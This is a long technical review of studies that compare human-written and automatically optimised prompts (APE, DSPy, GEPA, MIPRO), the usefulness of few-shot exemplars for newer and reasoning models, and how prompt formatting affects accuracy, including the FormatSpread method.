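*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested seven sources of instructions on 13 open models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, GPT Neo, LLaMA and OPT families. Five of the nine tasks were classification, such as sorting news articles by topic. Two were multiple-choice and two were open trivia questions. The human-written instructions came from PromptSource, a public collection of curated templates for more than 170 datasets.

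Raw accuracies are hard to average over such different models, so Ajith and colleagues report a mean relative gain. For method $i$ on task $t$, it is

$$\bar r_{ti}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}100\times\frac{s_{tmi}-\mu_{tm}}{\mu_{tm}}$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of models, $s_{tmi}$ is the method's accuracy with model $m$, and $\mu_{tm}$ is the average accuracy of all the methods with that model. Suppose the methods average 60% with one model and 30% with another. A method that scores 66% and 33% is 10% above average with each model, so its mean relative gain is 10. The unit is a percentage of the average, not percentage points.

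In the table, a win means the highest mean relative gain on a task. The last column shows the zero-shot gain on AG News, the news-topic task.

| Source | How it produces an instruction | Zero-shot wins | Few-shot wins | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No instruction | 3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Generic | A stock line such as "Solve the following task:" | 0 | 1 | 3.6 |
| PromptSource | People wrote it | 6 | 1 | 5.8 |
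| Ad hoc | Random ChatGPT paraphrase of a PromptSource instruction | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Low Perplexity | The paraphrase most predictable to the target model | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| APE | Search over a model's proposals | 0 | 0 | −15.6 |
| RLPrompt | Reinforcement learning assembles a string of words | 0 | 1 | 4.9 |

Without exemplars, hand-written instructions were best on six tasks and omitting the instruction was best on the other three. None of the three automatic methods (the last three rows) was best on any task. PromptSource's largest leads over the average were 17% and 22%, on the two sets of trivia questions. APE was above average on only one task.

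APE's worst result was on AG News. One of its instructions for that task listed the categories as "World, U.S., Business, Sci/Tech, or Sports", but the dataset has no "U.S." label. Because the gains on a task sum to zero, APE's −15.6 raises the other six methods' gains by an average of 2.6, so some of their apparent success on AG News is due to APE's low score. RLPrompt's instruction for the same task was the meaningless "Tools undergradCam firmwareCam", yet it did almost as well as the human-written one.

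With six exemplars in the prompt, the instruction mattered much less. On seven of the nine tasks, every method was within 1.4% of the average. Prompts without an instruction performed best most often, and Ajith and colleagues suggest omitting it from few-shot prompts for models of this size. The results barely changed when they added random capitals, spacing and misspellings to the query. No instruction or a generic one was best on six tasks, and APE was best on one.

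They also measured sensitivity to the exemplars. For each instruction, they tried 16 random choices of exemplars and 16 random orders, and took the standard deviation of the accuracies in each case. Changing the exemplars gave deviations of about 2 to 8 points depending on the task, but on any one task the seven methods' deviations were within a point of each other. On AG News, for example, they ranged from 6.7 to 7.4. Changing the order gave deviations of about 1 to 6 points. The widest gap between methods was 1.35 points, on a task about emotions in tweets, where the human instructions and their paraphrases were the least sensitive to order but also the least accurate. None of the methods reduced this sensitivity, which isn't surprising because none was designed to.

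### Instructions found on a different model

The 13 models may have been a poor test of APE. They were small and trained only to continue text, whereas APE was designed on InstructGPT, a much larger model trained to follow instructions.

The way Ajith and colleagues ran APE strengthens this reply. They used OpenAI's DaVinci to propose and score the instructions, then tested the highest-scoring ones on the 13 open models. APE's designers had already found that its instructions lose a lot of accuracy on a model other than the one that scored them. InstructEval therefore shows that APE's instructions transfer poorly between models, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one, but it doesn't show how well APE performs when it searches on the target model. PromptSource's instructions weren't fitted to the 13 models either, and they transferred better.

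APE's results did not consistently improve with model size. On classification, APE was 6.1% below average with models of at least 6 billion parameters, compared with 3.1% below with smaller ones. On the trivia questions, it rose from 4.9% below average with the smaller models to 5.3% above with the larger ones. With the LLaMA models, it was the best method on those questions, at 12.6% above average compared with 7.8% for PromptSource.

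### Trigger tokens and soft prompts

*Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that manual prompts were best in 13 of 24 set-ups and second-best in eight more. The study tested neither Auto-CoT nor APE, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against automatic prompts in general.

It tested two older techniques on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. Both techniques need access to the model's internal weights. AutoPrompt inserts ten "trigger tokens" into the prompt and uses the model's gradients to choose them. The other technique starts from a hand-written prompt and turns it into a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers that needn't correspond to any words. In every set-up, the team also fine-tuned the model on 8 to 1,000 labelled examples per class, so the tests differ from how people use current chatbots.

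The result depends on the task even for these techniques. Manual prompts scored highest in 13 set-ups, 11 of them on three datasets that test whether one text follows from or answers another. On the other three datasets, which cover film reviews, spam and offensive tweets, manual prompts scored highest in two of 12 set-ups. Across all six datasets, soft prompts scored highest in eight set-ups, fine-tuning without a prompt in three, and AutoPrompt in none. With 16 examples per class on one of the text-pair datasets, AutoPrompt scored 53.4%, the soft prompt 59.5% and the manual prompt 74.1%.

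The human baseline is better than most because its prompts were also chosen through a small search. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tried four to six manual prompts per dataset and kept the best.

### Translation experts against GEPA

A much closer comparison comes from Smartling, a translation company. In *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026) compared zero-shot prompts written by in-house experts with prompts produced by GEPA, on data labelled by professional linguists. GEPA started from a minimal DSPy prompt rather than from the experts' prompts, and used a larger model to optimise the prompts for each target model.

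The three tasks were terminology insertion, in which the model corrects a translation to use the terms in a glossary; translation from English into ten languages; and quality assessment, in which the model decides whether a translation contains an error and names the error's type and severity. Each cell in the table gives the experts' score, then GEPA's.

| Target model | Glossary terms used | Translation (BLEU) | Errors detected (F1) | Error types (F1) |
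|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.86 / 0.88 | 57.9 / 59.3 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.90 / 0.91 | 57.6 / 56.2 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.94 / 0.92 | 60.8 / 58.5 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 58.8 / 59.1 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.74 | 46.1 / 47.3 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

The two kinds of prompt scored about equally on terminology. The glossary scores are slightly biased towards GEPA, because the team ran it with three objectives and reported the best result for each measure. When the team split the task into three stages, each with its own prompt, GEPA scored significantly higher with three models. With GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, GEPA's prompts used 91% of the terms and the experts' used 82%. But the experts' single prompt had already reached 90%, so much of GEPA's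 gain came from improving a three-stage design that the experts didn't need.

The experts' and GEPA's prompts also scored similarly on translation, measured by BLEU, which is based on how much the output overlaps with a human translation. The only difference between them that was clearly larger than noise was with Gemini, where the experts' prompts scored higher. With Qwen, the unoptimised DSPy prompt scored 48.0, above both.

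In quality assessment, experts' prompts were better than GEPA's at detecting errors with all five models, significantly so with three, while GEPA's were mostly better at naming the error type. GEPA's objective probably contributed to this difference. It awarded 1 point for correctly passing a clean translation, but only 0.5 for detecting an error, with up to 0.5 more for identifying its type and severity. At the accuracy GEPA reached, a detected error was worth about 0.75. Flagging a translation therefore had a higher expected reward than passing it only if the chance of an error was above about 57%, whereas a high F1 score requires flagging less certain cases too.

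The model may have flagged too few translations with every prompt. About 65% of the translations contained errors, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.79 if errors are the positive class. That is higher than the score of any prompt in the table.

GEPA had an advantage over the experts because it used labelled data systematically and wrote a separate quality-assessment prompt for each language, while the experts wrote one for all of them. But the team ran GEPA in its "light" mode, which tests few candidates, and this favoured the experts. The team didn't test expert prompts with exemplars or a chain of thought, so the study doesn't show how GEPA compares with a good few-shot prompt.

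### Twenty hours of prompt engineering

Schulhoff and colleagues did include a few-shot human prompt, in a case study that describes Schulhoff's own work in unusual detail. He was an expert who had written a widely used guide to prompting. The task was to find signs of "entrapment", the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, in posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts. He had 121 labelled posts to work with, and the team kept another 100 for testing.

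The work took 47 steps and about 20 hours. The first prompt scored 0 because the model didn't return usable answers. A prompt that described entrapment and asked for a yes or no answer had an F1 score of 0.40, and adding ten labelled posts raised it to 0.45. The best prompt scored 0.53 and contained ten exemplars with reasoning. The model wrote that reasoning itself, after being told the right label for any exemplar it had got wrong, so the prompt falls somewhere between Manual-CoT and Auto-CoT.

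Some of the hand-written prompt's success was accidental. The prompt engineer had mistakenly pasted in an email about the project twice. Removing the duplicate lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45, and so did replacing the names in the email with invented ones. Rerunning the same prompt could also change the score by 0.04.

The team then ran DSPy for 16 iterations, with a random search over exemplars. The resulting prompt had 15 labelled posts without reasoning and one with model-written reasoning. It scored 0.548 on the test posts, and Schulhoff and colleagues report that the expert's prompts did much worse on the same posts. His 0.53 comes from the development posts, so the gap on the test posts was larger than the difference between these two scores.

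DSPy's precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952 imply that it found 20 of the 21 posts with entrapment and raised 32 false alarms. With only 21 such posts, a few different answers would change the score noticeably. The expert and DSPy also used different versions of GPT-4, which may account for some of the difference between their scores.

In the case study, the expert saw too many false alarms and told the model to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped. Clinical specialists later explained that entrapment is often implicit and that missing someone at risk may be worse than a false alarm. DSPy's prompt didn't contain the mistaken instruction, but DSPy was maximising the same F1 score, which didn't reflect these clinical priorities.

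### Reasoning written by experts

Itoku, Theil and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested the two halves of a prompt separately in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*. The task was to decide whether one skill is essential to another, as verbal communication is to mentoring. Four annotators labelled 973 pairs independently and all agreed on only 22%. They then spent about 50 hours settling their disagreements and writing down 314 of their reasons.

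The team used the guidelines from those discussions to expand the instruction from a single sentence to about ten lines. DSPy's MIPRO optimiser produced about 40 lines. The table shows zero-shot F1 scores.

| Target model | One sentence | Experts' instruction | MIPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
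| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

MIPRO scored highest with every model, although by only 0.02 in the last row. The paper gives MIPRO's starting prompt as the single sentence in one place and the experts' version in another. If it was the experts' version, the last column shows what MIPRO added to the experts' work, not what it achieved without it.

The team then kept MIPRO's instruction and added three or ten exemplars, with reasoning written by either the annotators or a model. This is close to comparing Manual-CoT with Auto-CoT. The model's reasoning gave better results in every configuration except Haiku with three exemplars, with the largest advantage, 0.17, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten exemplars with the annotators' reasoning helped the two older models but lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking by 24%.

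The annotators wrote their notes to record why they had settled on a label, not to teach a model. MIPRO generated six versions of the reasoning for each exemplar and used validation scores to choose among them, but nobody wrote and tested six versions by hand. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that experts explain things badly.

### First drafts and eleven examples

Automatic prompting tends to improve accuracy most when the starting prompt is weak. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how the bank Nubank uses a model to check its customer-service agent's conversations. They compared brief hand-written "starter prompts" with prompts generated by GEPA on four of these checks, using GPT-4.1-mini.

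| Check | Always the commoner label (%) | Starter prompt (%) | GEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Verifying the customer's input | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Checking delivery data | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Concise replies | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

GEPA gained 15 and 20 points on the two checks where the starter prompt was at best slightly more accurate than always giving the same answer. It gained three and four points on the others. The 20-point gain comes from a dataset of 90 conversations with about 27 in the test set, so it represents five or six answers. The 78% baseline accuracy for the card-reissue check is also hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, where Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4.1-mini gave every test case the same label with the starter prompt. That would put its accuracy near 51%.

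GEPA also used human input here. Three specialists labelled every conversation and explained each decision in writing, and the optimiser model received these explanations. The starter prompts were too short to contain much of this knowledge.

The advantage disappears when there are very few labels. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write prompts to sort tweets into five levels of sentiment according to their own judgement. Most were graduate students who used language models daily but had little experience of labelling data. They wrote rules and added labelled tweets as examples, and GPT-4o turned their description of the task into an instruction.

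After about five rounds of revision, these prompts agreed with their writers' labels on 54.6% of tweets, barely more than the initial 54.2%. The team then gave DSPy the same material, with an average of 11 labelled tweets per person. DSPy's documentation recommends 300 or more examples for MIPRO, one of the four optimisers tested. The four scored between 52.8% and 53.5%. Each average is based on 1,000 tweets and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither the people nor DSPy detectably improved accuracy.

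### Why the results differ

The table puts the comparisons that used DSPy or GEPA in order of the labelled data available to the search.

| Comparison | Human prompt | Labelled examples | Automatic prompt compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Naphade and Huang | Few-shot, by non-experts | About 11 | 1 to 2 points lower |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Few-shot, by one expert in 20 hours | 121 | Higher |
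| Gupta and colleagues | Brief zero-shot draft | 63 to about 620 | 3 to 20 points higher |
| Itoku and colleagues | Zero-shot, from experts' guidelines | About 640 | 0.02 to 0.38 higher (F1) |
| Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues | Zero-shot, by experts | About 1,500 to 1,900 | Mixed |

Eleven labels were too few for an automatic search to work. Above that, more data didn't widen the lead of automatic prompts over hand-written ones, and the study with the most data found no consistent winner. The quality of the hand-written prompt seems to matter more than the amount of data. Nubank's short drafts left out much of what its specialists knew, while Smartling's experts had presumably included most of their knowledge in their prompts.

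A test on another kind of task fits this explanation. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) gave models examples and had them work out regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns in text. The most important part of the prompt was a clear description of the syntax and the answer format. Adding a strategy written by GEPA brought only a limited gain, which was smaller on harder patterns. Automatic search may not improve a hand-written prompt much if the prompt already specifies the task properly.

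Human effort is hard to compare because automatic methods depend on it too. Amazon's annotators spent about 50 hours agreeing on the labels that MIPRO later used, more than twice as long as Schulhoff spent on his prompt. A company that already has reliable labels can run an optimiser cheaply, but a company without them must either pay for labelling or rely on an expert's judgement. If it relies on the expert, it may have no good way to tell whether the prompt works.

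There is less evidence on how model strength affects the comparison. In the Amazon study, MIPRO's lead was close to zero with the strongest model, but it was also small with the weakest, which may have been unable to use a 40-line instruction. At Smartling, GEPA's prompt produced better translations than the experts' prompt with GPT-4.1-mini and worse ones with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, although neither difference was significant. Stronger models can often interpret a vague instruction correctly, which would leave less room for an automatic search to improve the prompt, but these studies weren't designed to test that.

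Part of an apparent gain can also come from the software around the prompt. DSPy puts instructions into its own template, and in one comparison in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), even the unoptimised DSPy version did better than a carefully written manual prompt. Smartling's result for translation with Qwen shows the same effect. A study can separate the benefit of the search from that of the template only if it includes the unoptimised version, as Smartling's did.

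The choice of human baseline can reverse a result within one paper. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) reports 86.5% accuracy with DSPy, which is higher than with its manually tuned prompts but lower than the 88.4% it reports for zero-shot prompts with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

Many prompts in use are written by people and language models together. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed AI agents and found that people had written 34% of the prompts by hand and 45% with a language model's help, while 9% came from a prompt optimiser. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues suggest starting GEPA from an expert's prompt, which would combine the two approaches, but they didn't test it.

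## Whether examples still help strong models

Auto-CoT and Manual-CoT are both based on the assumption that a model reasons better when its prompt includes worked solutions. That was true of GPT-3 in 2022. If newer models no longer benefit, it matters much less whether a person or a procedure writes the examples.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested the assumption on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems from school competitions. They used open-weight models trained to follow instructions, mainly Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 and Ministral-8B. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box (`\boxed{}`), so the zero-shot prompt was a form of Zero-Shot-CoT.

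### A scoring error that favoured exemplars

At first the exemplars seemed to help. On GSM8K, prompts with hand-written exemplars from Wei and colleagues consistently outscored the prompt without any. But the scoring script was partly responsible. OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two open-source evaluation programs, took the last number in a reply as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a box earlier. In one case the model correctly boxed 6 and the script recorded 12. These invented endings show how that can happen:

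| End of the reply | Last number | Boxed number |
|---|---|---|
| "She must walk at `\boxed{6}` miles per hour to finish the 12-mile trail." | 12 | 6 |
| "So the answer is `\boxed{6}`." | 6 | 6 |

Every exemplar ended like the second reply. A model given eight of them tended to end its reply the same way, so the script found the right number. The exemplars made correct answers easier to extract, and the resulting scores looked like evidence of better reasoning.

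When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores. This first comparison was instead unfair to the few-shot prompts, because they had rescored only the zero-shot replies. Their later experiments used the corrected script for every prompt.

The uncorrected scores still help show which part of an exemplar the model was copying. The team blanked out the exemplars' questions, then the solutions except the phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Scores fell at each stage and ended at the zero-shot level. The closing phrase raised the score a little even without any reasoning before it.

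This error distorts comparisons between zero-shot and few-shot prompts. It should distort comparisons between Auto-CoT and Manual-CoT much less, since both show the model how to end its answer.

### Seven ways of choosing exemplars

With the corrected script, the team gave each model eight examples from the datasets' training questions. The team selected these at random, by similarity to the query, by number of reasoning steps, or by one of four more elaborate methods, most of which select for variety or balance it against similarity. In most configurations, the few-shot prompts scored about the same as the zero-shot prompt or lower.

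Changing the number of exemplars made little difference. With Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, which is two or three problems. On MATH, nearly every few-shot prompt scored below the zero-shot one.

These results can't rule out a small benefit. LLaMA3.1-8B failed on 183 GSM8K problems without exemplars and on 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were failed in both conditions. When so many answers change in both directions, chance could easily hide a true difference of one or two points. The lack of a gain is more convincing because it recurs across models and selection methods, and on the larger MATH set.

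The exemplars may also have been slightly worse than they could have been. None of the seven methods was Auto-CoT, and the solutions came from the datasets. Pushkin and colleagues found such solutions less effective than those generated by the target model.

Exemplars did help weaker models. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B gained significantly even with the corrected script, so the exemplars must have improved their reasoning. LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether exemplars help, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than the older Qwen-7B. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models have already seen large amounts of worked reasoning in training. Their findings are compatible with those of 2022, when even the largest models still gained much from prompts.

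### Stronger exemplars and blank ones

Exemplars written for GPT-3 might be too easy for newer models, so Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought in which it checks and revises its reasoning before it answers. Its solutions were so long that the team used at most four at a time.

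These exemplars generally beat the traditional ones on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. In a few settings they also beat the zero-shot prompt, for instance on MATH when the 72-billion-parameter model was shown six solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max. But the gains over zero-shot were small and irregular, and the models didn't learn to check their work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

The team then damaged the exemplars by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word of the solution with "XXX". In most settings accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. GPT-3 had been far more sensitive to mismatched answers in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 test, although wrong answers can mislead a model in a way that masked text can't.

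Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. This is a little overstated, because exemplars that lower accuracy on MATH must have some effect. The results with blanked-out solutions support the narrower conclusion that these models make little use of the reasoning in the exemplars.

If a row of "XXX" works about as well as a real solution, it can hardly matter who wrote the solution. On problems like these, Auto-CoT and Manual-CoT would probably score about the same, and a one-line instruction would match both with a much shorter prompt. Who wrote the exemplars still matters when they hurt performance, as the dataset's solutions did for Mathstral-7B in Pushkin and colleagues' experiment.

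Copying the form of an exemplar can also lower accuracy. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models five solved GSM8K problems that showed only the answers. The models stopped writing out their working, so the share of replies longer than a few words fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the team kept replies short both with and without exemplars, the same exemplars raised accuracy by 2.87 points. They contained some useful information, but without the length limit, suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy more than that information raised it.

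### Conflicting results on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought unprompted, so exemplars have less to add. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models, three from the Qwen3 family and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The exemplars for each query were the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They lowered every model's accuracy. On AIME 2025, one exemplar lowered it by roughly 6 to 16% and three by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three exemplars lowered it by 4 to 8%.

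In one failure, the query was about choosing chairs in a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three consecutive chairs. The exemplar had a rule against adjacent pairs, and its solution listed every pair. The model applied the exemplar's rule to the query and forbade any two neighbouring chairs, when it should have used the exemplar's method of listing the forbidden patterns.

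This resembles the potato problem from the Auto-CoT experiments, except that here the exemplar's solution was correct. Both studies used the most similar exemplars, which may be the worst choice. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about a varied set like Auto-CoT's.

Wang and colleagues also made the exemplars useful with a method called Insight-to-Solve. The model compares the exemplar with the query, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the query without seeing the exemplar's solution. Averaged over three open models, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 42.7% without exemplars to 47.8%. But the method calls the model several times per question, and taking the majority of three zero-shot answers gave 45.8%. On GPQA, the method scored 51.1% and the majority vote 50.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra computation. GPT-4.1 showed a larger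 gain on AIME, from 34% to 48%, but the team reported no majority vote for that model.

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about exemplars. They gave six sets of mathematics problems to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using short worked solutions as exemplars. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

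| Model size (parameters) | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | One exemplar | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 billion | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| 14 billion | 6.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| 32 billion | 10.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

The gains are very large, but the scores in the first column seem too low. Wang and colleagues measured the same 7-billion-parameter model at 42.0% on the following year's exam, also without exemplars, and the two exams are unlikely to differ that much in difficulty. Ge and colleagues used a bare template of "Question:" and "Answer:" and had the model choose the most likely token at every step. With this setup, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 414 reflections such as "Wait" per problem, which suggests that it was repeating itself without making progress. Adding five exemplars reduced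 the average to 2.6.

The step-by-step phrase reduced the reflections to 7.8 but raised accuracy only to 13.3%, so stopping the loops can't be the whole explanation. Still, the experiment mainly shows that exemplars can make up for a poor set-up. Wang and colleagues' baseline is more realistic for anyone whose model already works properly without exemplars. Even in Ge and colleagues' results, the 32-billion-parameter model did much better on GSM8K with the phrase (92.0%) than with five exemplars (83.2%).

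### Outside mathematics

Exemplars may add least in mathematics, since models have been trained heavily on it and the task needs little explanation. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a less familiar task, drawing conclusions from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Exemplars raised accuracy by 28.7 points for Llama 2 Chat 7B, 25.1 for Claude 3 Haiku and 16.3 for an early version of GPT-4o. As in mathematics, models that already did well changed little, though Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8 points. However, some of the models that gained were fairly strong for their time.

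Wan and colleagues found that exemplars chosen by search also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' exemplars, these were selected because they performed best on validation questions, and many of the tasks had an unusual form that a solved example makes clear.

The evidence is mixed on whether exemplars are most useful when the rules are unfamiliar. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on tasks in which some rule of the real world no longer holds, and few-shot prompts lowered the accuracy of nearly every model. A version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% without exemplars to between 88% and 98% with them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules. Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to 100%.

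Examples are not guaranteed to help even when a task depends on private conventions. In Amazon's skill-labelling study, adding examples with the annotators' reasoning lowered the strongest model's score, perhaps because the long instruction already covered most of what they showed.

### What developers advise

Advice from the companies that build the models broadly fits these results. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without exemplars first and adding a few if the output has more complex requirements. OpenAI warns that exemplars that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results, as happened with APE's rhyming prompts. It also advises against "think step by step", which it considers unnecessary for these models and sometimes harmful.

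There is independent evidence that such phrases can do harm. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 of 14 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints such as a word limit. All the models did worse on a second instruction-following test. In the study of generalisations, models that had scored above 75% lost an average of 11 points with chain-of-thought prompting, though GPT-4o improved.

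On current models, developers control the amount of reasoning with a setting, such as GPT-6.2's effort levels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't discuss exemplars or step-by-step phrases. It advises developers to describe their project's conventions in words, including which existing code to reuse and when to add a test.

Anthropic has recommended examples more strongly. In 2025 it advised using three to five varied, relevant examples and said that more would improve performance, especially on complex tasks. An earlier version of its advice called examples particularly effective for structured output and specific formats. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still lists examples among its techniques.

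The companies' advice differs less than it seems to, because their exemplars mostly show what the output should look like. OpenAI's general guide gives a sample prompt for a team that writes JavaScript for a very old browser and separates words in variable names with underscores. The instruction states both rules, and a single exemplar answers a question about storing a first name with `var first_name = "Anna";`. That line shows the naming rule, the older keyword `var` and an answer without commentary. It contains no reasoning, so writing it with Auto-CoT or Manual-CoT would not improve it. Someone who knows the team's conventions has to supply it, or a procedure has to find it in the team's existing code.

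## Measuring how much formatting matters

Most of the comparisons so far tested each prompt in a single format. If the format alone can change accuracy by several points, a prompt that wins by three points with colons after its field labels might lose with dashes instead. To measure the effect, researchers change the format while keeping the wording and exemplars fixed, and test every version on the same questions.

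### One prompt in four formats

Here is a zero-shot prompt for classifying restaurant reviews, in four equivalent formats:

```
Format 1
Is the review positive or negative?
review: The soup was cold.
label:

Format 2
Is the review positive or negative?
REVIEW: The soup was cold.
LABEL:

Format 3
Is the review positive or negative?
review - The soup was cold.
label -

Format 4
Is the review positive or negative?
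review: The soup was cold. label:
```

Each of the last three changes one feature of format 1. Format 2 has capitals, format 3 has dashes, and format 4 puts both fields on one line. Suppose a model scores 84%, 79%, 86% and 71% with them (these numbers are invented). If $a_i$ is the accuracy with format $i$, the format spread is

$$\max_i a_i-\min_i a_i = 86-71 = 15 \text{ points}$$

Testing a fifth format could widen this spread but not narrow it, so spreads are only comparable when they cover similar numbers of formats. Some of the spread is also due to chance. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, testing them on 100 questions would give an average spread of about 14 points. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 4.5 points. In practice, formats tested on the same questions share many of their errors, so chance adds less than this.

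### Four measures that can disagree

Spread uses only the best and the worst format. The mean accuracy shows what to expect from a format picked at random, and the worst-format accuracy shows what an unlucky choice would give. The standard deviation measures how far the formats typically lie from the mean. These measures can rank two prompts differently, as in this invented example with eight formats:

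| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by format | 88% in seven, 72% in one | 86% in four, 74% in four |
| Mean | 86% | 80% |
| Worst format | 72% | 74% |
| Spread | 16 points | 12 points |
| Standard deviation | 5.3 points | 6.0 points |

Prompt A has the better mean and standard deviation, but prompt B has the better worst case and spread. A is the better choice for anyone who can avoid its one bad format.

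Real results can look like prompt A. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 characters as the separator between exemplars. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. But its mean across the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

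A small spread in scores across formats doesn't mean that a prompt works well. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B scored between 13.9% and 22.9% on one task across ten formats, and between 62.4% and 83.9% on another. The spread on the first task was less than half as large, but the model did badly on that task in every format.

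Models can score very low with the worst version of a prompt, at least older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of reworded prompts in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst wording, 45.5 points below its score with the best.

Instructions with higher average grades also tend to have lower standard deviations. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, where a model graded answers to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, from 1 to 100. They call this a scaling law, but some of it is a result of the grading scale, because an instruction that averages 98 out of 100 has little room to vary. Their versions also changed the wording and added noise, so the result isn't specific to formatting.

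### How FormatSpread works

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, the usual way to measure format spread. FormatSpread describes a format with a small grammar. Each field has a descriptor such as "Review", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. A spacing string joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets.

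Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. For example, "Review:" can become "REVIEW -" but not "Comment:". Other rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break inside a field when the fields share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

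The grammar allows far too many formats to test fully, so FormatSpread works with a sample.

1. Draw a random set of formats equivalent to the task's original one.
2. For each format, keep an estimate of its accuracy that includes the uncertainty.
3. Draw one plausible accuracy at random from each estimate, and test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
4. Update that format's estimate and repeat until half of the budget is gone.
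5. Spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way, choosing the lowest draw each time and reusing the earlier results.

The random draw in step 3 is

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\ \beta_i+N_i-S_i)$$

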